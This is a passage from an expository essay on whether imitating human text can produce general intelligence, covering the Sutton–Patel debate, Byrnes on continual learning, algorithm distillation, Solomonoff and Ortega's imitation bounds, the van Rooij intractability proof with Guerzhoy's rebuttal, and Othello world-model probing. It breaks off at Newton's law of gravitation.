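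He also separates people from the world too sharply. He told Patel that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world does in response. That describes a chatbot's own replies, but a base model learns to predict everyone in a transcript, including the student who objects to the professor's answer. Laboratory reports also contain results as well as procedures. Text records many consequences of other people's actions, although the model can't run an experiment to learn what the text leaves out. How good a world model it can build from these records is an empirical question.

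### Imitation as a starting point

Patel's main reply was that imitation gives a system a good place to start learning from experience. If a system were rewarded only for giving the correct total of Turing's sum, typing six random digits would succeed about once in a million attempts, whereas a system that had learned to imitate clerks who are right nine times in ten would succeed almost immediately. Patel pointed out that models trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

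Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of a mathematical step but has to learn the consequences of an action in the world. He accepted that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but said that in practice it always has been, because researchers become attached to that knowledge and lose to people whose methods make better use of growing computing power. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" made the same argument, and many developers of language models cite it in support of their own approach.

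The two also disagreed about how children learn. Sutton said that infants wave their hands and move their eyes with no examples to copy, and that psychologists don't recognise imitation as a basic process of animal learning. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that Arctic seal hunting takes too many steps for anyone to work out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to trial and error.

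He made the point about children more precisely in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview with him and a former student. A teacher can tell you that the capital of France is Paris, but nobody can show you how to move your muscles to say "Paris". People who imitate a sound copy the result and have to find the movements for themselves. Language models do differ from children in this way, but the difference makes imitation easier for the models, because their outputs are the same tokens that appear in the record and they have no movements to find.

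In October 2025 Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, put Sutton's case more strongly than he had during the conversation. He argued that most of the computing power spent on a language model goes into running it, when it learns nothing, and that even its training requires the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of human experience. Patel still thought that imitation was a useful step. AlphaGo started from human games of Go and became better than any human player, although AlphaZero, which started without them, was stronger. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had compared training text to fossil fuels. Patel wrote that fossil fuels will run out, but that people needed them to get from water wheels to solar panels.

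Patel also claims that imitation is just reinforcement learning in which each attempt lasts for one token and the reward depends on how well the model predicted it. But in training, the model always receives the writer's actual token, whatever it predicted, so a bad guess never affects the text it sees next. In chess, a learner that makes a bad move has to deal with the position that results.

### Animals and ghosts

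Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, doubts the two examples people usually give to show that learning from experience alone could work. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) argues that Go is a simple, closed world and that animals don't start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it could never do if it had to begin by twitching its muscles at random. Much of that ability comes from evolution. Engineers can't rerun evolution, so they train networks on internet documents, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". In his view this produces something more like a ghost than an animal, an imperfect replica distilled from what people have written. Later training might make ghosts more like animals, or the two might grow further apart. Karpathy's *The space of minds* lists some of the pressures that shaped animals, including the need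 to stay alive in a dangerous world and to live in groups.

Patel pointed out a weakness in the comparison with evolution in his October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy*. The genome is too small to hold an adult's knowledge, so evolution must have supplied mainly a way of learning, whereas training on text supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that training supplies both. A model stores facts from the internet, but it also develops small internal algorithms, including some for learning from examples in its input. He suspects that the facts hinder the model, and would like to remove many of them and keep the algorithms.

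By 2026 the dispute with Sutton had narrowed. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, told Sequoia Capital that developers could do as much training as they liked before releasing a model, and that his only big disagreement was with stopping training at release. He gave the example of people who lose their sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet.

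Developers can't get this result by leaving training switched on, because a whole network updated on one new example at a time loses much of what it had learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Javed says the coding tool Cursor avoids this by collecting data from many users before each update, but then users can't teach their own copies anything specific. Sutton thinks forgetting is "totally curable". He would give each weight its own learning speed, very slow for most, and keep adding new units with random weights. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to develop these ideas.

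### A frozen copy of a learner

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. People have this ability, so a complete copy of a person would too. Steven Byrnes, who favours copying the brain's learning algorithms, argued in March 2026 that a language model cannot acquire the ability by imitation.

He means much more than remembering new facts. He says no set of notes could replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old becomes a world expert. A group of human geniuses sealed in a building for a hundred years would come out with new sciences and new schools of philosophy, although no new information had gone in.

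Byrnes's argument is about a deep Q network, a kind of system that learned to play Atari video games in 2013. The network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward it can expect from taking action a in situation s. When an action brings a reward r and leads to a new situation s′, the network can work out a better estimate:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here the maximum is over the possible next actions a′, and γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the network estimated that a move in the game Breakout would earn 2 points, but the move scored 1 point and the network now estimates that the best next move will earn 3 more. If γ is 0.9, the better estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so training adjusts the weights to raise Q(s, a) from 2 towards 3.7. After a great many of these adjustments, the network's play improves from random to expert.

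The argument then has three steps.

1. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, watches a deep Q network improve over a million updates and learns to predict its moves.
2. Engineers freeze the transformer's weights and let it play by making the moves it predicts.
3. To go on improving as the original does, the transformer must reproduce the effect of changing weights with its activations alone. These are the temporary numbers it computes from whatever is in its context window, the stretch of recent input that it can take in at once.

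Byrnes expects it to fail at the third step. It would not keep improving for another ten million moves or find strategies that the original had never shown it. Similarly, he thinks a language model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but not the process of learning it.

Byrnes grants that an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power would succeed. Solomonoff induction considers every program that could have produced the recorded moves, including the deep Q algorithm itself. With enough data the predictor would settle on that algorithm, and running it would reproduce all the later learning. A transformer can only choose among the functions that its own layers can compute. Training will find the one closest to the original, but it may still be a poor match. Each update to the original's weights starts from the result of the one before, and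 the number of layers limits how many steps a transformer can do in sequence. If each layer could do the work of one update, a model with 100 layers could do about 100 updates, not a million. Byrnes accepts that transformers can imitate a small number of updates in this way. He thinks a machine can find out what millions of updates would produce only by carrying them out, which would mean running a learning algorithm of its own.

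This challenges premise (2). What a physicist will say after twenty years of research depends on what she has learned in that time, and if Byrnes is right, no quantity of records would let a frozen transformer predict it. But the difficulty comes from freezing the weights rather than from imitation, since a transformer would have the same number of layers if reinforcement learning had set its weights. Imitation could also train a system that does change its weights in use. Byrnes has agreed that if engineers wrote down a range of learning algorithms, they could in principle use imitation to find the one that best matched a particular learner. He also does not conclude that language models are stupid or could never become superintelligent.

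### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes applies the argument to language by imagining that engineers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training text. They then put linear algebra textbooks into the model's context window and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer directly. He predicts that the model would fail.

The textbooks might explain that multiplying the vector (1, 1) by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) gives (3, 3), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector of the matrix with eigenvalue 3. A model could surely follow the arithmetic, but the idea of an eigenvector depends on matrix multiplication, which depends on matrices and vectors, and the rest of the subject adds many more ideas that depend on one another. A student needs weeks or months to learn them, and the early chapters change her brain so that the later ones make sense.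 The model's weights don't change, so whenever it produces a token, Byrnes says, it has to look at the books "with fresh eyes" and make sense of them in one pass through its layers.

Nobody has run this experiment. As indirect evidence, Byrnes notes that companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and that some people doing highly original work found that models fell back on familiar ideas. The second kind of evidence goes out of date quickly, and AI systems have made mathematical discoveries since he wrote. But a new proof built from known concepts would not refute his claim, which is about learning and extending a whole body of new concepts.

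### Writing things down

An obvious reply is that the model can take notes. Levesque's Book B shows how much fixed rules can achieve when the result of each step is written down for the next. A language model that writes out its reasoning also reads what it wrote, so it can take far more steps in a row than it has layers. Byrnes accepts that a model could in principle carry out any computation this way, even one it didn't understand. But premise (1) doesn't require understanding if the answers are right, so he needs to show that the method would be hopelessly slow or that training would never find it.

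Byrnes's critics describe a more plausible way for notes to work. The model could write an explanation of matrices suited to what it already knows. When it later reads that explanation, its activations could represent the new concept, much as changed weights would. Reinforcement learning could train the model to write explanations that help, and to try another when it has failed to understand. Byrnes answers that such notes are just more textbook material, and that good textbooks already contain helpful explanations. He doubts that any text could get a model that had never seen linear algebra to understand eigenvectors in a single pass. The comparison with textbooks seems hasty, since a model can test its own notes on exercises and keep the ones that work. But nobody has shown that this would be enough to learn a whole field.

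*Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes a practical version. After each task, the model would write short memories, which stay in its context window, and longer documentation, which it can look up. To train the model to write useful notes, developers would give them to a fresh copy and set it a mixture of similar and unrelated tasks. The reward would depend on how well the copy did, with a penalty for long memories. Suppose the window holds a million tokens and a task needs half of them. At ten tasks a day, each adding 1,000 tokens of memories, the other half would fill in 50 days. By then the developer might have released a better model, which could take over the notes and shorten them.

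This could work well for learning a company's habits and procedures. But according to the proposal, a model becomes more intelligent only when its developers train the next version, and that is most of what Byrnes claims. A comment on the proposal describes another improvement, recursive language models. The computer stores a long input outside the model, and the model searches it with code and calls copies of itself to read the pieces. This method improved results even on inputs that would have fitted in the model's context window, though with GPT-5 it took several times as long. It helps a model find information in a large library, which is useful only if the model can understand what it finds.

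The context window has plenty of room for detail. In his conversation with Karpathy, Patel estimated that a version of the language model Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for every token of training text. For every token in the context window, it stores about 320 kilobytes of activations, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the context window to working memory. Byrnes's doubt is about concepts, not storage. He argues that someone from 30,000 BC with a searchable database of a thousand modern textbooks would still need years of study before they could design a laser sensor.

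Other proposals do change the weights. Patel suggests that a model could learn when to train itself on something it has just read, though he has heard that the simplest forms of this don't work well. In February 2026 the company Sakana AI described networks that read a document and immediately produce a small set of additional weights for a language model. If methods like these led to open-ended learning, they would provide what Sutton asks for, but the learning would come from the procedure that changes the weights, not from an imitation whose weights are frozen.

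### Imitating a learning algorithm

One experiment seems to contradict Byrnes directly. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran a reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and saved every observation, action and reward, from the first attempts to expert play. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it, by reducing its log loss. Because the recorded algorithm keeps improving, a transformer that sees several attempts at once can predict the next action well only if it accounts for the improvement. Laskin and colleagues then froze the transformer's weights and gave it new tasks. It improved from one attempt to the next, and needed less experience to do so than the original algorithm had.

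In a task called Dark Room, the player starts in the middle of a 9 × 9 grid and has 20 moves to find a goal it can't see. It knows only its own position and whether it has received a reward. In another task, the player has 100 tries on ten slot machines, and the algorithm that the transformer copied chooses machines that have paid well or that it has rarely tried. The odd-numbered machines were more likely to pay in 95 per cent of the training records, and the even-numbered ones in 95 per cent of the tests, but the transformer still learned which to choose. Transformers trained only on expert play did much worse.

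*Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper* offers a simpler explanation for the Dark Room results. The 81 possible tasks differ only in which square is the goal, so reaching the goal once identifies the task. The transformer only needs to wander until it finds the reward and then keep returning to that square. This would also explain why expert records were not enough. Experts always reach the goal, so a transformer trained only on their records never learns what to do when the reward doesn't come.

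That is probably what happened in Dark Room. The slot machines are slightly better evidence, because the transformer had to compare results over many tries, and a habit of choosing odd numbers would have hurt its results. But a learner in that task only has to track how often it has tried each of ten machines and what each has paid, while a deep Q network has a whole network of weights to change.

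Byrnes himself objects that this kind of research confuses learning from a teacher with learning how to learn. Suppose you watch a friend take an hour and twenty attempts to beat the final opponent in a video game, mostly because finding the opponent's weak point takes so long. You then win on your second attempt. You learned faster than your friend, but only because you had seen where the weak point was.

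Later work has not removed this doubt. Byrnes examined a June 2025 follow-up and found that none of its four learning curves showed the imitator doing better than the play it had seen in its context window. OmniRL, a 2025 system, trained on many artificial tasks and then adapted to unfamiliar ones with its weights frozen, which is harder to explain as copying a solution, but it did not outperform good algorithms trained on each task separately. A paper submitted to a 2026 conference described algorithm distillation as resource-intensive, sometimes unstable and dependent on large, carefully chosen datasets.

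### The experiment that would settle it

Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, complains that researchers keep measuring how smart AI agents are and not how much they learn. A test of Byrnes's claim has to measure learning, and Byrnes has suggested one. Laskin and colleagues let the original algorithm run until it had mastered each task, so their records included excellent play. Researchers could instead end every record while the algorithm was still mediocre, train a transformer on those records, freeze its weights and let it keep playing. The game would have to require strategies that no record contained and that one lucky success could not reveal. As a control, they could train a second transformer on the same attempts in random order, which would remove the steady improvement. If the first transformer kept getting better, as the original algorithm does when it runs longer, and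 the second did not, imitation would have produced a real ability to learn.

Success in a video game wouldn't show whether a language model could learn a new science. To test that, someone would have to train a model on data that excludes linear algebra, then give two copies of it the same textbooks and as much time and space for notes as they could use. Only one copy would be able to change its weights. If the frozen copy solved new problems as well as the other, Byrnes would be wrong about language models. If only the copy with changing weights succeeded, he would be right that notes are no substitute for changing the weights. If both failed, the main obstacle would be how the model learns from so few books, rather than the frozen weights.

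## What mathematics proves about learning to imitate

Premise (2) is that a machine can learn from records of behaviour what an intelligent agent would do. Mathematicians can ask whether any possible learner could do this, and how much data and computing time it would need. One theorem shows that an ideal predictor learns to imitate any agent whose behaviour a computer program could generate, with a limit on its total error however long it continues. Another is supposed to rule out any practical method of learning to behave even slightly like a person. Both can be true, despite seeming to conflict, because nobody can run the ideal predictor. Neither theorem depends on facts about people in particular.

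### Every program at once

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a way of predicting that uses every computable explanation of a record at the same time. A program p, for this purpose, is any rule that a computer can follow to give a probability to each possible next symbol after any history. Solomonoff induction gives each program a starting weight of

w(p) = 2^(−length of p in bits),

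so each extra bit halves the weight. The programs use a code in which no program is the beginning of a longer one, which ensures that the weights add up to no more than 1. The probability of a whole record x is then the weighted sum of the probabilities that the programs give it:

M(x) = Σ w(p) · p(x).

As the record grows, programs that predicted it well gain weight relative to the others. Suppose a 20-bit program describes a clerk who drops a carry once in a thousand sums, and a 30-bit program describes one who drops a carry once in ten. The shorter program starts with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer one. The real clerk does thirty sums and drops a carry in three. Each dropped carry multiplies the longer program's relative weight by 0.1/0.001, or 100, and each correct sum multiplies it by 0.9/0.999, or about 0.9. After the thirty sums, the longer program has about 58 times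 the weight of the shorter one.

The mixture includes a simulation of every neuron in the clerk's brain. It also includes every shorter rule that gives the same probabilities, and those rules start with more weight. Solomonoff induction is therefore a method of imitation, and it favours the process that produced the record only if that process has a short description.

### A limit on the total error

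The proof that this works is short. Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, gives a version of it. Suppose the record really comes from one of the programs, q. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so M(x) ≥ w(q) · q(x). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−ln M(x) ≤ −ln q(x) + ln(1/w(q)).

The left side is the mixture's total log loss on the record. The first term on the right is the true program's loss, which no predictor can improve on average. The mixture's total expected excess loss over the record is therefore at most ln(1/w(q)).

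If the true program is 1,000 bits long, this limit is 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms), however long the record is. Over a million symbols, the average excess is at most 0.0007 nats per symbol. The expected excess at each step can't be negative, so it must shrink towards zero for the total to stay finite.

A limit on the total loss is much more useful than a low average, which can hide poor predictions on rare questions like the professor's. If the professor always answers correctly, guessing evenly among the numbers from 1 to 20 adds 3.00 nats of loss per answer, while the true program has no loss. The ideal predictor could guess like this at most about 231 times, on average, before reaching its limit of 693 nats, no matter how rarely the questions came up.

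The 1,000 bits have to cover the whole record, including both the student's questions and the professor's answers. The length also depends on the programming language, but changing the language adds at most the length of a program that translates between them.

### Letting the predictor act

Ortega extends Solomonoff's method from a predictor that only observes to an agent whose own actions are part of what it predicts. Each program in the mixture therefore generates both the agent's actions and the world's responses. The agent samples its next action from the mixture's probabilities, which is the same as picking one program at random, according to the current weights, and doing what that program would do.

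The extension requires a change in how the weights are updated, because the agent's own actions are not evidence about the world. Imagine two programs with equal weight that agree on how a kitchen responds to everything a cook might do. One gives early salting a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, so the agent salts early with probability 0.5. Suppose it does, and then treats its own choice as evidence. The weight of the program that favours early salting rises to 0.9, and the probability that the agent salts early next time rises to 0.82, although it has learned nothing about cooking. Real sequence models can make the same mistake. Ortega avoids it by making the new weight of each program proportional to

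w(p) · ∏ p(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ),

where oₜ is the world's response to action aₜ after history hₜ. The product contains no factor for the probability of the agent's own actions. Other people's actions do count, because to the agent they are part of what the world does.

An agent without a reward also needs some other standard of correct action. Ortega uses the counterfactual target action, which is what the world would have done next if it had continued in the agent's place. Ortega's plain-language version of the paper gives the example of someone learning to cook with a chef, who takes some steps and leaves others to the learner. On the learner's turn, the target is the step, never observed, that the chef would have taken with the dish in its current state.

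### How demonstrations limit the agent's errors

The learner can still approach a target that nobody sees, because it sees what the chef does on other occasions. Ortega's proof assumes that chance decides who takes each step, and that the learner takes it with some probability ρ, which can depend on what has already happened. But who takes the step must not depend on what the chef is about to do, and the learner must have no sign of whose turn it is until it has fixed its prediction.

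Let Δ be the expected excess log loss of the learner's prediction of the chef's next step. It is the same whoever takes the step, because the learner makes the prediction beforehand. On average, each step therefore adds (1 − ρ)Δ to the total for the chef's turns and ρΔ to the total for the learner's turns. The chef's steps are part of the record the learner watches, so Solomonoff's bound limits their total to ln(1/w(q)), where q is the program that generates the world. The total for the learner's turns can be larger by a factor of at most r, the largest value of ρ/(1 − ρ):

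Σ E[Dₜ] ≤ r · ln(1/w(q)).

The divergence Dₜ is Δ at the learner's turn t. It measures how far the learner's probabilities for its own next action are from the chef's.

Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates the chef and the kitchen, and a fair coin decides who takes each turn. Then r is 1 and the total divergence is at most 693 nats. If the situation always determines what the chef does, the learner will depart from it at most 693 times on average, even if they cook together forever. If the learner takes nine steps in ten, r is 9 and the limit rises to about 6,240. For a chef who varies, the theorem limits how often the learner's probabilities can be seriously wrong. With a fair coin, they can differ from the chef's by more than 0.1 at most about 35,000 times on average.

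These limits apply to the situations that the learner's own cooking creates. If the learner oversalts a soup, the chef may take the next step and show the learner how to deal with it. Premise (3) requires a machine to cope with its own mistakes, and under Ortega's conditions some of the demonstrations show it how.

The result also covers any computable rule that gives a response to each prompt. For each such rule, Ortega constructs a series of lessons from which the agent would learn it. New prompts keep appearing in these lessons, and after a finite number of large errors the agent responds well even to prompts it has never seen, so it can't just be memorising answers. These rules include ones that maximise reward, as Sutton wants, and ones that keep learning, which is why Byrnes could grant that an ideal predictor would reproduce a learner's later progress.

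The conditions of Ortega's theorem are demanding, though. If the chef demonstrates only the easy steps and leaves the hard ones to the learner, the demonstrations are a biased sample. If a bell rings before each of the learner's turns, two programs could make the same predictions about everything the chef does without a bell but differ on what to do after one, and no demonstration would show which was right. Language models are closer to this second case. In ordinary training the writer always supplies the next token, and in use the model has to produce every token of its reply, so chance does not decide whose turn it is. A model may still carry over what it has learned, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee, as Ortega points out, that the agent will be safe or earn a high reward, since an agent that copies a careless chef will cook carelessly.

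### Why nobody can build the ideal agent

Solomonoff induction needs very little data but far more computation than anyone could carry out. The ideal agent would have to consider infinitely many programs, including some that run forever without producing anything, and no method can identify all of those in advance. Restricting it to programs of exactly 1,000 bits would still leave about 10³⁰¹ strings to try, far more than the 10²⁰⁰ entries in Levesque's impossible book of sums.

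No computable predictor can match the ideal mixture either. For any predictor that a computer can run on a string of 0s and 1s, a second program can run that predictor at every step and output whichever digit the predictor gave the lower probability. The predictor loses at least ln 2 on every digit of the resulting string, so its total loss grows without limit. The ideal mixture would learn to predict the same string with a finite total loss, because a program generated it.

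The second program is only slightly longer than the predictor it defeats. A predictor that learns every string that a program of up to n bits can generate must therefore be at least roughly n bits long, because one of those programs would defeat a much shorter predictor. Ortega cites Shane Legg's 2006 proof of this and concludes that a more general learner must always be larger.

Engineers can ignore strings designed to defeat their predictor, provided that human behaviour does not resemble such strings. They need a method that works on people and runs in a reasonable time. Some cognitive scientists think they have proved that no such method exists.

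### A proof that human-like behaviour is intractable to learn

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia who wants to build a human-like machine from examples. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, and make Dr. Ingenia's job easier than a real engineer's in several ways. The examples contain no errors and are an unbiased sample of what people do. Any learning method is allowed, including ones that nobody has invented yet. And the machine has to be only slightly better than chance at behaving like a person.

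Each example is a pair (s, b), where s is a situation described in n bits and b is something a person might do in it. The examples come from a probability distribution D. The AI-by-Learning problem is to find a program A, no more than K bits long, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set that people might show in situation s, so |B_s| / |B| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. If two of eight behaviours are human-like in every situation, this chance is 25 per cent. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. If it is 1/n² and situations are 100 bits long, the program needs to behave like a person only 25.01 per cent of the time. The learning method can also fail most of the time, as long as its probability of success, δ(n), shrinks no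 faster than one over a fixed power of n.

A problem is tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, n. For an input of 100 bits, a method that needs n³ steps takes a million, while one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes more than 10³⁰. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that AI-by-Learning is intractable because a method that solved it could also solve a problem that computer scientists already have reason to think is intractable.

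They call this other problem Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of examples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. We are promised that either an efficient program of at most k bits gets every y right, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, even though the two cases are very different. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems are intractable, though Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that this is still unproved.

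Anyone with a fast method for AI-by-Learning could solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour, set K equal to k, and run the learning method on the examples.
2. Test the resulting program on new examples.
3. Repeat these two steps many times and keep the best program.
4. If it does clearly better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

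If a perfect program exists, then in at least one attempt the method will almost certainly find a program that beats chance, but it can't find one if no program of that size beats chance. The whole procedure would be fast. If NP-hard problems are intractable, this contradicts Hirahara's result, so there can be no fast method for AI-by-Learning.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that learning human-like behaviour would take an astronomical amount of time and data, and that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". They expect it to be "wrong in exponentially many situations", however impressive it looks, and they think anyone who finds such a system very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. They add that engineers can't avoid the difficulty by training a system on one ability at a time, because learning each ability quickly and combining them quickly would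 be a fast way to learn the whole, which they conclude is impossible.

Solomonoff's bound suggests that the obstacle here is time, not data. If some k-bit program gets every y right, a weighted mixture of programs that compute y from x would make about 0.69k mistakes on average. A fairly small number of examples would therefore contain enough information to predict the rest. Hirahara's result is about how long it takes to use that information.

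### Human behaviour or any behaviour?

The proof has a serious gap, which the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy identified within weeks. The meaning of D changes partway through the proof (Guerzhoy, 2024, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*). When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, D is the distribution of what people do. But in step 1 above, the examples come from Perfect-vs-Chance and could follow any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. A method that had learned to imitate people might fail completely on those examples, and there would be no contradiction.

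Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by applying the proof to a different task. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, which neural networks learned to classify well in 2012. If we replace "human-like behaviour" with "the right label for an ImageNet photograph", the proof works exactly as before and appears to show that what those networks did is intractable. It would also show that no machine can learn the trivial task of telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

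The proof shows that every fast learning method fails on some distribution, if the usual assumption about NP-hard problems is correct. To apply this result to people, one would have to show that their behaviour follows one of the hard distributions. Guerzhoy compares this to satisfiability, the problem of finding true or false values for variables that make a formula true. Satisfiability is NP-hard in general, but it is easy for formulas whose clauses contain at most two variables, so the hardness of the general problem doesn't show that a particular formula is hard.

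Engineers don't need a guarantee of success on every distribution to succeed on the distribution of human behaviour, even though they don't know in advance what it is. Guerzhoy reads van Rooij and colleagues as implying that their restriction to distributions a computer can sample efficiently is significant. This restriction excludes some very strange possibilities but still allows many that have nothing to do with people, such as one in which every response is the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that no known method can predict the result.

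Step 4 also works only because the learned program has at most k bits. A larger program might beat chance even where no k-bit program can, so its success would not show that a perfect k-bit program exists. The reduction therefore does not rule out a fast method that finds a program much longer than the shortest one that works. Developers of language models don't look for the shortest program, and often improve their models by making them larger.

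Guerzhoy's objection seems to refute the claim that van Rooij and colleagues have proved that human-like AI is intractable. It appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the original theorem. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown that human-level AI is inevitable.

The very low standard in AI-by-Learning also makes the theorem harder to apply to people. Hardly any strings of a hundred letters are sensible English, so a random string has almost no chance of being a human-like reply. A language model that gave a sensible reply only one time in a hundred would be far above chance, and current models do much better than that. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that the theorem is about what happens as situations become more complex. But language models can now process whole books, and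 their replies are still nothing like random strings. Models may fail to match people in many other ways, but fast methods can evidently learn human behaviour well enough to beat chance at the sizes anyone has tried.

### How much structure human behaviour has

Guerzhoy thinks the only way to repair the theorem is to define human-like behaviour precisely and show that it, or some interesting part of it, is hard to learn. A person could work through a hash function with pen and paper, and a machine that saw only the inputs and outputs would probably never learn to predict the outputs. But if the record included the written working, each line would follow from the previous one by a simple rule. Guerzhoy adds that a program for the procedure may well be in the training data too. Other cases are impossible to learn but not very interesting. For example, nobody can predict messages that someone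 encrypts with a secret list of random digits, and we don't consider a person less intelligent for failing to.

A learning method can also succeed because it suits the data. Networks that look for small local patterns and combine them into larger ones do well on photographs because photographs have that kind of structure. No method is best for every distribution, but some method may be very good for the distribution that people produce. Nobody has proved that the methods now used for language models are good enough, or that better ones don't exist.

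Guerzhoy offers a different reason to think an efficient process could produce human language. If people are entirely physical, a physical process on Earth has already produced creatures that use language. If no efficient process can do this, then either something exponentially unlikely happened here or NP-hard problems are tractable. This is a good argument that a feasible process can produce minds. It is weaker support for premise (2), which is about learning from records of behaviour, because evolution relied on which animals survived and had billions of years.

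Even if NP-hard problems are intractable in the worst case, the cases people care about may often be manageable. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, argues that AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits we would get if every problem with easily checked solutions were also easy to solve. This is evidence that worst-case theorems are a poor guide to practice, though it doesn't show which parts of human behaviour are manageable.

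Solomonoff's bound quantifies how much structure is needed. The more regular people's behaviour is, the shorter the program that generates it, and the less data the ideal predictor would require. Nobody knows how long that program is. If it were 8 billion bits long, enough to hold the human genome, the bound would be about 5.5 billion nats. If it had one bit for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the bound would be about 69 trillion nats.

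A predictor that gives 26 letters and the space equal probability loses about 3.3 nats on each character of English. If English carries about one bit per letter, the true program loses about 0.7 nats, so guessing this way loses an extra 2.6 nats per character. The limit for a program the size of the genome would allow the ideal predictor to guess this way for about 2 billion characters, or a few thousand books. The limit for the synapses would allow about 27 trillion characters, or more than fifty million books. Neither figure is a good estimate for people, because the genome leaves out everything a person learns from experience, and many details of the synapses probably don't affect what anyone writes. Both figures are also upper limits, and the ideal predictor would learn common patterns such as spelling long before it reached either one.

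Developers can measure a language model's total loss, but they can't tell from it how close the model has come to the true program. Turing stipulated the differential analyser's probabilities, so the lowest possible average loss in predicting it is easy to calculate, but nobody knows the corresponding figure for human text. If a model's loss stops falling, the remaining loss may come from choices no predictor could foresee or from reasoning the model has not learned.

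## Does accurate prediction produce a model of the world?

A low loss shows that a model predicts well, but not what it learned in order to do so. Defenders of prediction expect a system that can predict the professor's answers to have acquired a world model, an internal representation that it can use to work out what would happen in its surroundings. Sutton denies that language models have world models.

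Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that people have applied the term "world model" to learned simulators, video generators and even policies. A system may represent only the current state of its surroundings, such as where the pieces are on a board, or it may also represent the dynamics, meaning what each possible action would lead to. It needs the dynamics to work out the result of a new action.

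### A board that nobody showed the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can change many squares, so which moves are legal later depends on the whole game so far.

In 2023 Kenneth Li and others trained a transformer with 25 million weights to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the list of squares already played. They didn't tell it the rules or show it a board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the researchers then trained a second network, called a probe, to read the board from the transformer's activations, and the probe could recover every square.

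The probe might have computed the board itself from an encoded list of moves. But the researchers also changed the activations to match a slightly different board, for example with one disc flipped. The transformer then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board rather than the real one, so it was apparently using the board to choose moves. Neel Nanda and others later found that a linear probe was enough. A linear probe only takes weighted sums of the activations, so it can compute very little itself. It succeeded when the researchers labelled the discs "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, but not when they labelled them black and white. This makes sense, because the rule for a legal move is the same whichever colour is moving.

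Later studies mostly support these findings. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes how the network first updates its representation of the board, then uses it to find the legal moves. It also cites evidence that even a single-layer network represents the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game. They recovered the layout of the board from all seven, with up to 99 per cent accuracy, using a method that needed no labelled boards.

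Prediction can therefore produce a representation of something that never appears in the data. But Othello is a favourable case, because a network probably couldn't predict legal moves well without keeping track of most of the board. Planetary orbits are a harder test, since people predicted them accurately before anyone had a theory of gravity.

### Good orbits, bad forces

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This was enough to predict where a planet would be, but it did not explain why. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law that also applies to many other problems. The force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is

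F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant.

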